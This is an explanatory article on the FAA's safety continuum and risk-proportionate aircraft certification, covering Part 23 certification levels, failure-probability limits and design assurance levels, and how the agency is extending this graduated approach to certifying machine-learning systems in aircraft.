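# The FAA safety continuum and risk-proportionate certification as a template for AI assurance

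## What the safety continuum is

The safety continuum is a policy of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator of civil aviation. Under it, the level of safety that the FAA requires, and the effort that the maker must put into proving it, depend on the risk that an aircraft and its use pose. Requirements are strictest for scheduled airliners, lighter for small private aeroplanes, and lighter still for experimental aircraft and small drones. The FAA rewrote its rules for small aeroplanes along these lines in 2016. It now plans to bring machine learning into aircraft in the same graduated way, which makes the policy a possible model for judging the safety of AI systems in general.

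### How the FAA certifies an aircraft

Certification starts from an airworthiness standard, the set of safety rules that a design must meet. Part 25 of the FAA's regulations covers transport-category aeroplanes, which include airliners, while Part 23 covers aeroplanes with up to 19 passenger seats and a take-off weight of up to 19,000 pounds. Part 21 sets out the certification procedure (Sovero, 2026, *Aircraft Certification*). The maker shows through analysis and tests that the design meets every applicable rule, and the FAA then issues a type certificate, which approves the design. The factory and the finished aircraft need their own approvals, which the FAA lists separately in its outline *Continued Operational Safety*.

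Many rules state what a design must achieve but not how the maker must prove it. The method of proof is called the means of compliance. Industry committees write many of these methods as consensus standards, and the FAA decides whether to accept them. For Part 23, it has accepted standards from ASTM International, a standards body, in some cases only with added provisions (FAA, 2025). *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016), the final rule that rewrote Part 23, also lets applicants propose their own method. If a design has a feature that existing rules do not cover, the FAA writes special conditions for that project, which adds time and expense for both the agency and the applicant.

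### Failure conditions and design assurance levels

Engineers rank the systems in an aircraft by what would happen if each one failed. They call the effect of a failure on the aircraft and the people in it a failure condition, and grade its severity on a five-level scale.

| Failure condition | Typical effect in an airliner | Design assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | A |
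| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people on board | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or much more work for the crew; possible injuries | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, well within the crew's ability to handle | D |
| No safety effect | None on safety | E |

The design assurance level (DAL) grades how rigorously the developer must build and check the system. Aviation needs this grade because software has no failure rate of the usual kind. Engineers can estimate how often a pump will wear out, but an error in code is there from the day it is written and has no effect until the wrong inputs arrive. Engineers therefore use probabilities for physical failures, with a usual limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours for an airliner, and rely on a disciplined development process for software. Under DO-178C, the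 industry's software standard, a developer working at level A must test every condition in every decision in the code and show that each one affects the outcome. At level D, the developer only has to test the software against its high-level requirements, and level E carries no obligations.

DALs rank the systems inside an aircraft, whereas the continuum ranks aircraft and their uses. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the agency's plan for machine learning in aircraft, gives an example in which the level a system needs depends on the aircraft. Level D may be appropriate for a system on a small drone whose failure could lead to loss of control, but a system in an airliner that could cause an unrecoverable loss of control would need level A.

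### The policy and its origin

The FAA has defined the continuum in several ways. The roadmap defines it as the "spectrum of risk levels acceptable to society". The final Part 23 rule describes a balance between an acceptable level of safety and the burden on society of achieving it, and adds in a footnote that "one level of safety is not appropriate for all aviation". The FAA had been more tentative in its proposal earlier that year, in March 2016, which said that one level "may not be appropriate". The proposal's footnote also explained that the agency accepts more risk, and asks for fewer demonstrations of compliance, when people use aircraft for personal transport. These definitions differ because the first depends on public attitudes to risk, which the FAA does not measure in any of these statements, while the balance in the final rule requires the agency to judge whether more safety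 justifies the burden.

The term goes back at least to 2013, when the managers of the Aircraft Certification Service (AIR), the FAA branch that approves designs, released a strategic plan that aimed to improve product safety "consistent with the Safety Continuum", according to the FAA's *A Blueprint for AIR Transformation* (2017). An overview presentation followed in 2014, and the Federal Register lists a paper called "Safety Continuum Doctrine" among the documents behind the Part 23 rewrite. The practice is much older than the name, since the FAA had kept separate standards for small and large aeroplanes for decades. In public, though, the FAA had favoured the slogan "one level of safety", which a column in the trade press, AIN's *Torqued* (2009), attacked as a myth that the agency repeated whenever a regional airline crashed. The slogan did little to prepare the public for the continuum,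 though it did not flatly contradict it, because it concerned regional and major airlines.

Scheduled airliners sit at the top of the scale. The small aeroplanes of Part 23 sit below them, and people mostly use these for recreation, training, personal travel and some commercial work. Experimental aircraft are near the bottom. They fly without a type certificate, on a special certificate that limits how operators may use them. Most small drones need no airworthiness certificate, and the FAA controls the risk by limiting their weight and where and how they fly.

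An aircraft's place on the scale depends on its use as well as its construction. For example, no electric air taxi, or eVTOL (electric vertical takeoff and landing aircraft), had earned an FAA type certificate by December 2026, according to AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026). But two companies were already carrying passengers under special airworthiness certificates for market surveys, as Planetizen's *Passengers in New York, California lift off in air taxis* (2026) reported. The FAA grants experimental certificates for market surveys, among other purposes, and the companies charged no fares for these flights. To sell tickets for the same trip in the same aircraft, they would need the type certificate.

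### The total-risk curve

The FAA argues that demanding the highest level of safety from everyone would kill more people. *Certification Discussion*, a set of FAA slides by Lawrence, Baker and colleagues on certifying drones, illustrates this with a graph that plots two risks against the extent of the safety effort. As effort grows, the risk of accidents from an inadequate safety programme falls, but the risk of accidents from a lack of safety innovation rises. Total risk, the sum of the two, is lowest somewhere in the middle.

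Suppose a regulator starts at the left end, with no checks, so designs with fatal flaws reach service. The first tests catch the gross errors cheaply, and total risk drops fast. Later tests look for rarer faults and cost more for each one they find. Every test also adds to the price of new equipment. The maker of a better stall-warning device for a four-seat aeroplane may sell too few to recover the cost of certifying it, in which case owners go on flying without one. Money spent on proving safety is also unavailable for other safety improvements. If *e* is the effort, *U(e)* the risk from unsafe designs and *D(e)* the risk from safety equipment that comes late or never, total risk is *R(e) = U(e) + D(e)*. It reaches its minimum where one more unit of effort removes as much risk as it adds, which is where −*U′(e) = D′(e)*.

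The continuum follows if the curves differ between kinds of aircraft, and there is good reason to expect this. An airliner's maker can spread the cost of proof over many seats and flying hours, so extra rigour holds back little useful equipment, while a single missed flaw can kill hundreds. The minimum therefore lies far to the right. A four-seat aeroplane has fewer seats and flying hours to absorb the cost, so extra rigour holds back more useful equipment, and a missed flaw endangers far fewer people. Its minimum lies further left.

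Lawrence and colleagues put no units on the axes and gave no data. The nearest thing to evidence comes from *The NEW FAR 23* (Gill, 2017), a New Zealand seminar talk that used some FAA slides. It describes how regulators stopped holding small aircraft to the one-in-a-billion figure and applied clearer standards suited to them. Gill says this led to a "glass revolution", in which electronic displays spread through light aircraft. He also said the average piston aeroplane was 40 years old. The FAA's advisory committee on Part 23 reached a similar view from industry experience, identifying prescriptive certification rules as a major barrier to fitting safety equipment in existing aircraft.

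This evidence supports the claim that heavy requirements keep new equipment out, but it does not show how many deaths result. Without that number, it cannot establish that the curve turns upwards, because newer displays do not necessarily mean fewer accidents. The FAA's summary of the costs and benefits of the 2016 rule does not provide the number either, and it credits the safety improvement to added requirements on stalls and icing. The rising half of the curve is plausible, but nobody has measured how steep it is or where the minimum lies. That leaves room for outside pressure. In August 2026, the FAA's departing deputy administrator, Chris Rocheleau, told a drone-industry audience that others were asking the agency to "lean into" new technologies, as Daleo (2026) reported in *Departing FAA Leader Says Agency Is Being ‘Nudged’ to Embrace Risk*.

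The bottom of the curve is the amount of effort that leads to the fewest accidents, so a regulator who aims for it gives up no safety. But weighing safety against "societal burden", as the final rule does, can justify stopping to the left of that point, where more effort would still save lives but would impose a burden that the FAA considers too great. The curve doesn't support that choice, which needs a separate argument about who bears the extra risk.

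### Accepted risk and the amount of proof

The footnote in the March 2016 proposal allows personal flying both more risk and less demonstration of compliance. The two usually go together, but a regulator could accept a higher failure rate and still require exhaustive evidence that the aircraft meets it, or keep the same target and check compliance less closely.

The FAA adjusts its oversight to its confidence in a company. Under its *Comprehensive Strategic Plan for AIR Transformation* (2018), firms with a proven system for checking their own compliance earn more control over the certification process. If a firm with a long, clean record and a firm new to the business apply to certify similar nine-seat aeroplanes, both designs must meet the same standard. The FAA accepts the same risk from each firm, but it examines less of the established firm's evidence itself.

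Even when the target stays the same, less checking makes it harder to know whether a design has met it. PASS, NATCA and AFSCME, three unions that represent FAA certification staff, raised this kind of objection in *Aircraft Certification “Transformation”* (2019). They opposed a plan to cut the share of certification resources devoted to direct involvement in projects from about 40 percent to 15 percent, and warned of profound effects on safety.

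The continuum is also distinct from performance-based rules, although the FAA combined the two in Part 23. A performance-based rule states the required result and leaves the design to the maker. A prescriptive rule fixes the design. For example, the old European rule for liquid-cooled engines in small aeroplanes set a minimum coolant tank capacity in litres. Either kind of rule can exist with or without risk tiers. Part 23 grew out of performance-based requirements from the 1930s and became prescriptive over several decades. While it was prescriptive, it sorted aeroplanes by weight and engine type. Part 25 has performance-based rules for aircraft systems but covers a single class of large aeroplanes. According to Gill, the continuum laid the foundation for the Part 23 rewrite, and performance-based rules came afterwards so that regulators would not have to amend their rules for each new technology.

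### Why some people may bear more risk

The policy is hard to apply to passengers on small charter aeroplanes. Like airline passengers, they pay a company and know little about aircraft, but the aeroplane may well be a Part 23 design.

Consent is the most natural justification for lighter rules in private flying. Pilots who own their aeroplanes know roughly what risks they are taking and can decline them. Charter passengers have agreed to fly, but probably not to a lower standard of design, because few of them know that the standards differ. The 2009 AIN column described television news anchor Brian Williams's shock at the gap between regional and major airlines. If a journalist did not know about that gap, buying a ticket is weak evidence of informed consent.

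The number of people on board explains the continuum better, though only partly. In the final Part 23 rule, the FAA called the risk exposure of most simple aeroplanes low because they carry few occupants. Suppose, for illustration, that an airliner with 150 people has a one in ten million chance of a fatal crash on each flight, a charter aeroplane with six people has a one in a million chance, and nobody survives either crash. The expected number of deaths per flight is 0.000015 for the airliner and 0.000006 for the charter, so a regulator with limited staff has reason to look at the airliner first. But each charter passenger still faces ten times the risk of an airline passenger, and having fewer people on board does not offset that.

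People on the ground gain nothing from a flight and have not consented to its risks. The risk to them explains much of how small drones are regulated, since these drones carry nobody and weigh little. It is also a reason to require less of a light aeroplane than of an airliner, because a light aeroplane usually does less damage when it crashes. But it does not determine how much protection passengers should have.

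The remaining consideration is cost. If airline-grade proof would make small aircraft unaffordable, the charter passenger might end up in an older aeroplane, in a car on a long road, or at home. Lighter requirements can then benefit the passenger, provided the savings go into newer equipment or cheaper flights. If the operator keeps the savings, it benefits from a risk that the passenger bears. The FAA's working definition of acceptable risk does not distinguish these cases, because it does not depend on who bears the risk. *SAS Acronyms and Definitions* (2022), a glossary for FAA oversight staff, defines risk as acceptable once further efforts to reduce it would make the operation less likely to succeed.

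The FAA recently had to choose between these justifications. Its *Draft Policy Statement Regarding Safety Continuum for Powered-Lift* (2024) based the safety objectives for winged aircraft that take off vertically on weight, passenger seats and whether the aircraft carried passengers for hire. Many commenters objected that the last criterion was inconsistent with the policies for aeroplanes and helicopters and could have unintended consequences. The Air Current reported that the FAA dropped this criterion in 2026 and kept four levels defined by seats and weight alone. Whether passengers pay therefore doesn't affect the design requirements. Paying passengers get extra protection from Part 135, the operating rules for commercial flights in small aircraft, which place stricter duties on operators than private owners face and add some airworthiness requirements.

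## How Part 23 ties requirements to risk

Until 2017, Part 23 sorted small aeroplanes by a combination of weight, number of passengers and type of engine. This worked while light aeroplanes were usually slow and simple. But as the FAA (2016) explained when it issued the new rule, new technology then allowed manufacturers to build fast, complex aeroplanes at weights previously found only in simple ones. The agency responded by adding stricter standards to Part 23, often based on the airliner rules in Part 25. Because Part 23 still sorted aeroplanes by weight and engine type, some of those standards also applied to simple, slow aeroplanes they were not meant for.

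### From weight to seats

In 2008 the FAA began a study of Part 23 with industry. The study team recommended sorting aeroplanes by performance and complexity, and putting general requirements in the regulations and detailed methods in industry standards. At public meetings in 2010, people asked the agency to go further and make simple, entry-level aeroplanes cheaper to certify by basing requirements on risk. An advisory committee of manufacturers, trade associations and foreign regulators took up the work in 2011. It reported a prevailing view in industry that companies could limit the business risk of certifying a new design only by avoiding anything novel. In November 2013 Congress passed the Small Airplane Revitalization Act, which ordered the FAA to replace prescriptive rules with performance-based ones. The FAA issued the final rule in December 2016 but delayed its effect until 30 August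 2017 so that FAA and industry engineers could train for it.

The FAA expected the rule's economic effects to be small. In 2015 dollars, it estimated total costs of $3.9 million and total benefits of $27.8 million, of which $17.9 million came from safety and $9.9 million from cost savings. The savings are better evidence about proportionate rules than the safety benefits, which come from the added stall and icing requirements. Discounted at 7 percent a year, the savings are $4.9 million, only $1 million more than the costs.

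The new rule has four certification levels, set by the number of passenger seats.

| Certification level | Passenger seats |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 2 to 6 |
| 3 | 7 to 9 |
| 4 | 10 to 19 |

The pilot's seat does not count, so a four-seat aeroplane with one pilot has three passenger seats and falls in Level 2. The rule also has two performance levels. An aeroplane is high-speed if its maximum operating speed exceeds 250 knots or Mach 0.6, and low-speed otherwise. Seats stand for the number of people a crash could kill, and speed is a rough guide to how demanding the aeroplane is. Neither measures complexity, which the 2008 study team had wanted to use. Complexity matters later, when engineers decide how much analysis each system needs.

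Some regulations refer to these levels directly, but many of the differences between levels appear only in the accepted methods of showing compliance. For example, the FAA's current list, *Part 23 Accepted Means of Compliance Based on ASTM Consensus Standards* (2026), allows certain simplified structural load calculations only for low-speed aeroplanes in Levels 1 and 2.

The regulations are now short because they don't specify how to meet them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the change three years after it took effect. In one example from its report, *Aviation Certification* (2020), the FAA condensed 32 regulations on the design and placement of instruments and equipment into one, which essentially requires markings to be conspicuous and clear. Makers who prefer the old prescriptive text can still use it as a means of compliance.

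### One requirement, from rule to proof

Section 23.2510 covers equipment whose failure no other section addresses. It requires more severe failure conditions to be less likely. A catastrophic one must be extremely improbable, a hazardous one extremely remote, and a major one remote. The section contains no numbers and does not mention certification levels.

For those, a maker can turn to the FAA's list of accepted standards, which links this section to F3230, a standard for safety assessment. The 2021 edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Safety Assessment of Systems and Equipment in Small Aircraft* (2021), defines "extremely improbable" as so unlikely that nobody expects it in the whole operating life of all aircraft of one type. The maker first works out what would happen if each function of the aeroplane failed, and grades the severity. A table then gives the aeroplane one of four assessment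 levels:

- I for Level 1 and 2 aeroplanes with a single piston or electric engine
- II for Level 1 and 2 aeroplanes with several engines or a turbine
- III for all Level 3 aeroplanes
- IV for all Level 4 aeroplanes

Engine type, which the FAA removed from the rule's own categories, therefore returns through the industry standard.

The assessment level sets the allowed probability of each kind of failure. For a catastrophic failure condition, the limit runs from one in a million per flight hour at level I to one in a billion at level IV. The severity of the failure condition and the complexity of the system determine how the maker must show compliance. For a minor failure condition, an engineer's appraisal of the design and installation is enough. A major one needs a qualitative analysis, which can be based on the service record of a similar system. Hazardous and catastrophic ones usually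 need a detailed quantitative analysis, although engineers may rely on judgement if the system is simple and conventional. At every assessment level, no single failure may cause a catastrophe. According to Lectromec, an aircraft-wiring company, makers of Level 1 and 2 aeroplanes also have a shorter, qualitative standard, F3309.

The FAA was slow to build its list of accepted standards. It accepted a first set of ASTM standards in May 2018 and no more until September 2020, by which time ASTM had issued four updates. According to the FAA's *Accepted Means of Compliance; Airworthiness Standards* (2020), the agency reviewed 35 standards that year as a basis for complying with 65 sections of Part 23. Further editions of the list followed, and the current one, with about 50 standards, took effect on 18 November 2026.

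The FAA accepted many of these unchanged, including the 2025 edition of F3230. But in nine of the standards, it rejected ASTM's tables of which requirements apply to which kinds of aeroplane, and said its own Policy and Standards Division would decide. The list is also meant for traditional aeroplanes. The FAA considers the standard for electric propulsion only project by project, and novel designs in general may need modified methods, so the list is least helpful to makers of the most unusual aircraft.

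### Where the failure probabilities come from

The limits in F3230 match those in an older FAA document, *System Safety Analysis and Assessment for Part 23 Airplanes* (2011), also known as Advisory Circular 23.1309-1E. It describes one way to comply with the previous rule on equipment failures, and the FAA still lists it as active. The circular sorts aeroplanes into four classes, which are separate from the four certification levels. Class I typically covers aeroplanes of up to 6,000 pounds with one piston engine. Class II covers those of the same weight with several engines or a turbine, Class III covers heavier aeroplanes, and Class IV covers the old commuter category.

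| Class | Minor | Major | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 10⁻³; D | 10⁻⁴; C/D | 10⁻⁵; C/D | 10⁻⁶; C/C |
| II | 10⁻³; D | 10⁻⁵; C/D | 10⁻⁶; C/C | 10⁻⁷; C/C |
| III | 10⁻³; D | 10⁻⁵; C/D | 10⁻⁷; C/C | 10⁻⁸; B/C |
| IV | 10⁻³; D | 10⁻⁵; C/D | 10⁻⁷; B/C | 10⁻⁹; A/B |

Each number is the upper limit on the average probability per flight hour, so 10⁻⁶ means one in a million. The letters are the design assurance levels for the primary system and, after the slash, for the secondary system that backs it up.

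The FAA derived the catastrophic limit for Class I from the accident record:

1. In restricted visibility, single-engine aeroplanes under 6,000 pounds had about one fatal accident per 10,000 flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes, a rate of 10⁻⁴.
2. Failures of the aeroplane's systems accounted for about 10 percent of these, which gives 10⁻⁵.
3. The FAA assumed that an aeroplane has about ten potential failure conditions that could be catastrophic.
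4. It divided the 10⁻⁵ equally among them, which leaves 10⁻⁶ for each.

The calculation is 10⁻⁴ × 0.1 ÷ 10 = 10⁻⁶. The circular contains no such calculation for heavier aeroplanes. The FAA says only that they have a lower fatal accident rate and therefore get a lower limit.

Under this method, a new aeroplane's systems must be about as safe as those already flying. That is a reasonable minimum, but it does not show that the public finds the risk acceptable, and the FAA's AI roadmap defines the continuum in terms of public acceptance. The result also depends on the assumption that an aeroplane has ten failure conditions. If a modern aeroplane had 50, each exactly at its limit, their combined probability would be 5 × 10⁻⁵, five times the target. The FAA allows for this by suggesting lower probabilities and higher assurance levels for aeroplanes with considerably more than ten.

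The loss of all attitude information illustrates the range. The attitude display shows a pilot in cloud whether the wings are level and the nose is up or down. The circular grades its total loss as catastrophic in a Class I aeroplane flying on instruments, and it would be just as serious in a 19-seat commuter. In a four-seat, single-engine aeroplane, the limit on the probability of this failure is one in a million per flight hour, and the software in both the primary and secondary systems must reach level C. In the commuter, the limit is one in a billion, and the software must reach level A in the primary system and level B in the secondary. Level C requires the developer's tests to run every statement in the code, which is far less demanding than level A's requirement to test every condition.

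The number of people on board explains little of this gap. If the failure kills everyone, the expected loss at the limit is 4 × 10⁻⁶ lives per flight hour in the four-seater and about 2 × 10⁻⁸ in the commuter with 19 passengers and two pilots. A limit five times stricter for the commuter would make the expected losses roughly equal, but the actual limit is a thousand times stricter. The rest of the gap comes from the better accident record of larger aeroplanes and from the FAA's wish to keep equipment affordable for small ones.

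The circular and the new rule sort aeroplanes differently, so the same design can get different limits. A single-engine turboprop with five passenger seats and a weight of 7,000 pounds would typically be in Class III, where the catastrophic limit is 10⁻⁸. Under the new rule it is a Level 2 aeroplane, and ASTM's 2021 table gives it assessment level II and a limit of 10⁻⁷, ten times looser. For a piston single under 6,000 pounds with seven passenger seats, the limit would tighten from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁸. The phrase "extremely improbable" has no fixed value either. In the November 2026 list, the FAA set it at 10⁻⁸ for Levels 1 to 3 in a standard on how systems interact with the structure, a hundred times stricter than the figure for a small single in the safety assessment.

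### What the rewrite has achieved

By July 2020, nearly three years after the rule took effect, the FAA had completed no type certificates under it, though 11 were in progress. According to the GAO, it had issued 11 supplemental type certificates, which approve modifications to existing aeroplanes. One company had won approval for electronic displays to replace vacuum-driven instruments, which the FAA considers more likely to fail than the displays.

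Certification had not become faster. FAA staff and industry representatives told the GAO that it could take longer than under the old rules, and one applicant waited two years for the agency to fully approve its means of compliance. Staff at one FAA office said an applicant had to produce ten times as much documentation as before because no document linked the ASTM standards to individual regulations. Some staff and companies also checked new methods against the old prescriptive rules, in case they had missed an important technical detail. Flexibility also created a problem for firms that modify aeroplanes, which may struggle to find out how the original design met the rules if its maker used its own confidential means of compliance.

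However, the developer of an electric air taxi told the GAO that the new rules had let it pursue certification more quickly, and that without them it would have gone to another country first. FAA officials expected reviews to speed up with experience. All of this evidence comes from interviews with staff at four of the FAA's eight certification offices, 13 companies and four associations, and it covers the first years of a new system. The GAO did not compare review times before and after the change.

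The FAA has since carried out five of the GAO's seven recommendations, and in 2022 it published a table linking each regulation to the relevant standards. But the recommendation to measure the rule's effects on safety, cost and innovation was still open in November 2024, so the forecast of $9.9 million in savings remains unchecked. The GAO found that the FAA was by then tracking innovative projects, the number of standards issued and the time it took to accept them. FAA officials said that data on the cost of regulation would be difficult to obtain.

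The GAO's review and follow-up also contain no accident rate for aeroplanes certified under the new rule. The FAA can identify safety incidents by aircraft type, but a reliable rate will take years to establish because new designs enter an old fleet slowly. The effect of a design rule would also be hard to isolate, because pilots' decisions cause most accidents in small aeroplanes.

The FAA introduced the circular's classes in 1999. In the 2011 edition, it credited them with the spread of electronic displays, which it said would otherwise have been too expensive for many Class I and II aeroplanes. It also cited a study that found lower accident rates in Capstone, an avionics demonstration programme in Alaska. This supports the idea behind the total-risk curve, but Capstone is better evidence that the equipment helps than that the lighter requirements led owners to install it. The benefit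 of the displays is also disputed. In 2010 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, found that light aeroplanes with electronic displays had fewer accidents overall than similar ones with conventional instruments, but a higher rate of fatal accidents.

### Should every passenger get the same level of safety?

In December 1995, after a series of fatal commuter crashes, the FAA accepted much of the common argument that anyone who buys a seat deserves the same protection, whatever the size of the aeroplane. It moved scheduled services in aeroplanes with 10 to 30 passenger seats from Part 135 to Part 121, the stricter operating rules for airlines. An aeroplane whose maker applied for a type certificate after March 1995 also had to meet the airliner standards in Part 25 before an airline could fly it under Part 121. A new 19-seat aeroplane certified under Part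 23 could therefore carry charter passengers but could not fly these scheduled services.

The FAA applied one level of safety to only part of the market. Scheduled flights with nine seats stayed under Part 135, as did charter flights in larger aeroplanes. Passengers' knowledge and consent are the same whether an aeroplane has nine seats or ten, so the boundary makes sense only as a compromise between protection and cost.

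The FAA's reply also rests mainly on cost. When it introduced the circular's classes, the FAA said that failure probabilities and software levels different from those for airliners "are justified", because they would help get new safety equipment into small aeroplanes. In the 2011 edition, it argued that a single class would make the equipment too expensive for much of the fleet. This argument follows the reasoning of the total-risk curve and is plausible for owners of old four-seaters. It is weaker for a company designing a new aircraft to carry paying passengers, because the company can spread the cost over many flights.

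The dispute over the powered-lift policy was about this case. Because the FAA dropped the for-hire criterion in 2026, an air taxi with four passenger seats now has the same safety objectives as a private aircraft of the same size. By contrast, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's special condition for these aircraft, first issued in 2019, requires those that carry paying passengers to meet the airliner figure of one in a billion for catastrophic failures, however few seats they have.

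The FAA leaves the extra protection for paying passengers to the operating rules, and the circular's figures give this approach some support. If system failures cause only a tenth of fatal accidents in restricted visibility, even perfect systems would lower the rate of these accidents from 10⁻⁴ to just 9 × 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. Better training, maintenance and weather limits can reduce the other nine-tenths. But suppose a good operator cuts those other accidents by a factor of ten, to 9 × 10⁻⁶. System failures, still at 10⁻⁵, would then cause slightly more than half of the remaining fatal accidents. As operators improve, their passengers' safety depends more on the design, which strengthens the case for a stricter design standard when passengers pay.

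## How the FAA applies the continuum to machine learning in aircraft

Design assurance levels rest on the idea that people write software deliberately. Engineers break aircraft requirements into system requirements and then software requirements, and programmers write code to meet each software requirement. A reviewer can trace a requirement to its code, and a line of code back to the requirement it meets.

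A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations. In machine learning, a training program adjusts the numbers in the network, called weights, until its outputs fit a collection of examples. The result may work well, but the FAA notes in its AI roadmap that it can have thousands of weights that nobody can trace to a higher-level requirement.

### Why the usual tests reveal little

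At the higher assurance levels, developers must measure how much of the code their tests exercise, because untested code may do something nobody intended. For example, a program might sound a horn if the aeroplane is below 500 feet with its wheels up. A test at 1,000 feet would not run the line that sounds the horn, and the coverage figure would show that some code was untested. A neural network doing the same job would run all its code at any height, since the inputs only change the numbers it multiplies. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) cites an experiment in which a single random input covered 100 percent of a network's code. Developers can therefore reach full coverage easily and learn almost nothing from it. Slides by the avionics maker Collins Aerospace (2023) add that full coverage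 cannot reveal unintended behaviour or a shortage of training data.

Machine learning also makes failure analysis harder. Engineers normally list the ways a part can fail and work out the effect of each, but it may be impossible to identify a trained model's abnormal behaviour in advance. The FAA's web page *Technical Discipline* concludes that assurance for these systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". There is no accepted means of compliance for them, but the agency still expects its existing regulations to be adequate, because they only require equipment to perform its intended function and keep the effects of failure acceptable.

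### The 2024 roadmap

An advisory committee asked the FAA for a plan in 2022, and the agency began writing it in May 2023 (Pham, 2024, *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*). The FAA signed Version I of the roadmap in July 2024 and promised periodic updates, but no later version appears to have followed.

The roadmap uses the safety continuum both to scale the burden of proof to the risk, as in Part 23, and to decide the order in which the FAA lets machine learning into aircraft. Companies are to start with experimental aircraft, small drones and functions whose failure would have minor effects, and the FAA will use what it learns there to write methods for more critical functions. Until general guidance exists, the agency and each applicant agree on criteria in an issue paper, a document that records how one project will deal with a new certification problem.

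The FAA also distinguishes learned AI from learning AI. A learned model is fixed before it enters service, so the developer can assess it once and then assess each update before release. A learning model keeps changing in flight, so nobody can approve every version. Its assurance would have to cover the learning process, perhaps through constant monitoring or recurrent certification. The FAA treats assurance of learning AI as a research topic and a lower priority. For learned AI in highly critical systems, it estimated in 2024 that regulators might agree on methods in three to five years, between 2027 and 2029.

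Starting with low-risk projects is sensible. They can show which evidence is useful and how models go wrong in service, but their flight experience alone can't show that failures are as rare as the highest tier requires. As a rule of thumb, *T* hours of operation without a failure support a failure rate of at most about 3/*T* per hour, with 95 percent confidence. A million failure-free hours would therefore support a limit of three in a million per hour. To support the airliner figure of one in a billion, a fleet would need about three billion failure-free hours, all in conditions like those of the intended use.

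### What the software standard asks at level D

Dmitriev and colleagues went through the objectives in DO-178C and found that a neural network could meet the existing standards at level D without any new rules, provided that the model is fixed after training and the developer divides the work as follows. Engineers first write ordinary requirements for what the network must do. They then train it as part of system design and hand it to the software team, which treats the finished network as a set of low-level requirements, the detailed instructions from which programmers write code.

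This arrangement works because level D has no objectives for low-level requirements.

| Activity | Objectives at level D | Objectives only at higher levels |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Write high-level requirements; define the software architecture; load the program on the target computer | Write low-level requirements and source code |
| Checking the requirements | High-level requirements are accurate and consistent, and trace to system requirements | High-level requirements are verifiable and follow set standards; algorithms are accurate |
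| Testing | The program meets its high-level requirements in normal and abnormal conditions and suits its computer; tests cover those requirements | The program meets its low-level requirements; tests cover those requirements and the structure of the code |

Only nine of the standard's 43 verification objectives apply at level D. From level C upwards, the developer would have to trace the low-level requirements, review them for accuracy and consistency, and show that the tests cover them. In a neural network, those requirements are the weights, which people cannot read, so Dmitriev and colleagues consider it impossible to trace them or show that the tests cover them. Testing the model on data could help with some of the review objectives. The code-coverage objectives are achievable but uninformative.

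One of the nine objectives at level D requires that, if a program reads its settings from a separate data file, the developer verify all the behaviour that results from the file. A file of weights looks much like a file of settings, and Dmitriev and colleagues say that verifying a large network in this way would be impossible. They avoid the problem by classing the weights as part of the design. Whether a large network can pass at level D therefore depends partly on how the developer classifies its weights, even though the classification doesn't change how the network behaves.

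Level D is a proportionate standard here, but it also omits the checks that a neural network would fail. It doesn't require developers to look inside conventional software either, and testing outputs against clear requirements is reasonable for a function whose failure would be a minor nuisance. But if doubts arose about conventional code, the regulator could still order an inspection of its internals, which isn't possible with a neural network. Success at level D therefore gives no reason to expect success at level C, and the approach depends on engineers having correctly judged the failure to be minor.

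### The cruise-level adviser

Collins Aerospace provided the first test of this approach with its Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests the best altitude to the pilot. A conventional algorithm can do this but needs a lot of computing, so Collins replaced it with a compact neural network. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, gives the fullest account. Cofer works for Collins, so the account is partly the company's own.

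Collins chose the function because little could go wrong. It received level D because it only makes recommendations, and a pilot decides whether to follow them. Kyle Ford of Collins said the company "started small" and wanted to test the certification path (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). Even so, the work with the FAA took more than a year.

Collins gave the FAA a white paper with three kinds of evidence:

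- a description of the network's design and of the conditions in which it would operate
- an account of the training data, how Collins collected and prepared them, and the tools and settings used in training
- test results showing that the network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability

The FAA agreed that evidence of this kind could show compliance and recorded the method in an approved issue paper, which applies to several of its minimum performance standards for equipment. The agreement covers how to prove compliance, and approving a finished product is a separate step. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA made no concessions for the network being only one component of a larger piece of software. The FAA was also more demanding than a literal reading of the level D objectives in DO-178C would require, because the evidence covered training data. DO-178C was written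 before machine learning was common and does not mention such data.

The case provides little evidence about level A, partly because the stakes were low but also because the network imitates a calculation that engineers already know how to do. They can in principle compute the right answer for any input and compare it with the network's output. A network that finds a runway in a camera image has no such reference. The FAA's roadmap lists these as separate uses of AI, with solving equations quickly in one category and recognizing images or surroundings in two others. Machine learning is most needed where nobody can write a conventional algorithm, and there engineers lack the means of checking that Collins had.

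### What level A would require

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) explores the other end of the scale. The report was produced for the FAA but is not FAA policy. It considers a hypothetical aircraft that has just touched down and must steer itself to the centre of the runway. Neural networks estimate the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and the flight management system and autopilot use those estimates to steer. The report assumes that this system is level A.

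The team built its safety argument around three properties instead of following DO-178C. The FAA and NASA are studying these properties as an alternative to that standard. Intent means that the requirements capture what people want from the system, correctness means that the system meets those requirements, and innocuity means that it does nothing else that is unacceptable. The team had earlier made this kind of argument for a level D system, where the operating conditions were simple and the worst outcome was minor. The problem at level A was that when a network gives a wrong answer for an image unlike those in its training data, nothing inside it reveals the mistake. The team therefore used three redundant units and required the flight management system to announce a failure if all three disagreed for ten cycles in a row.

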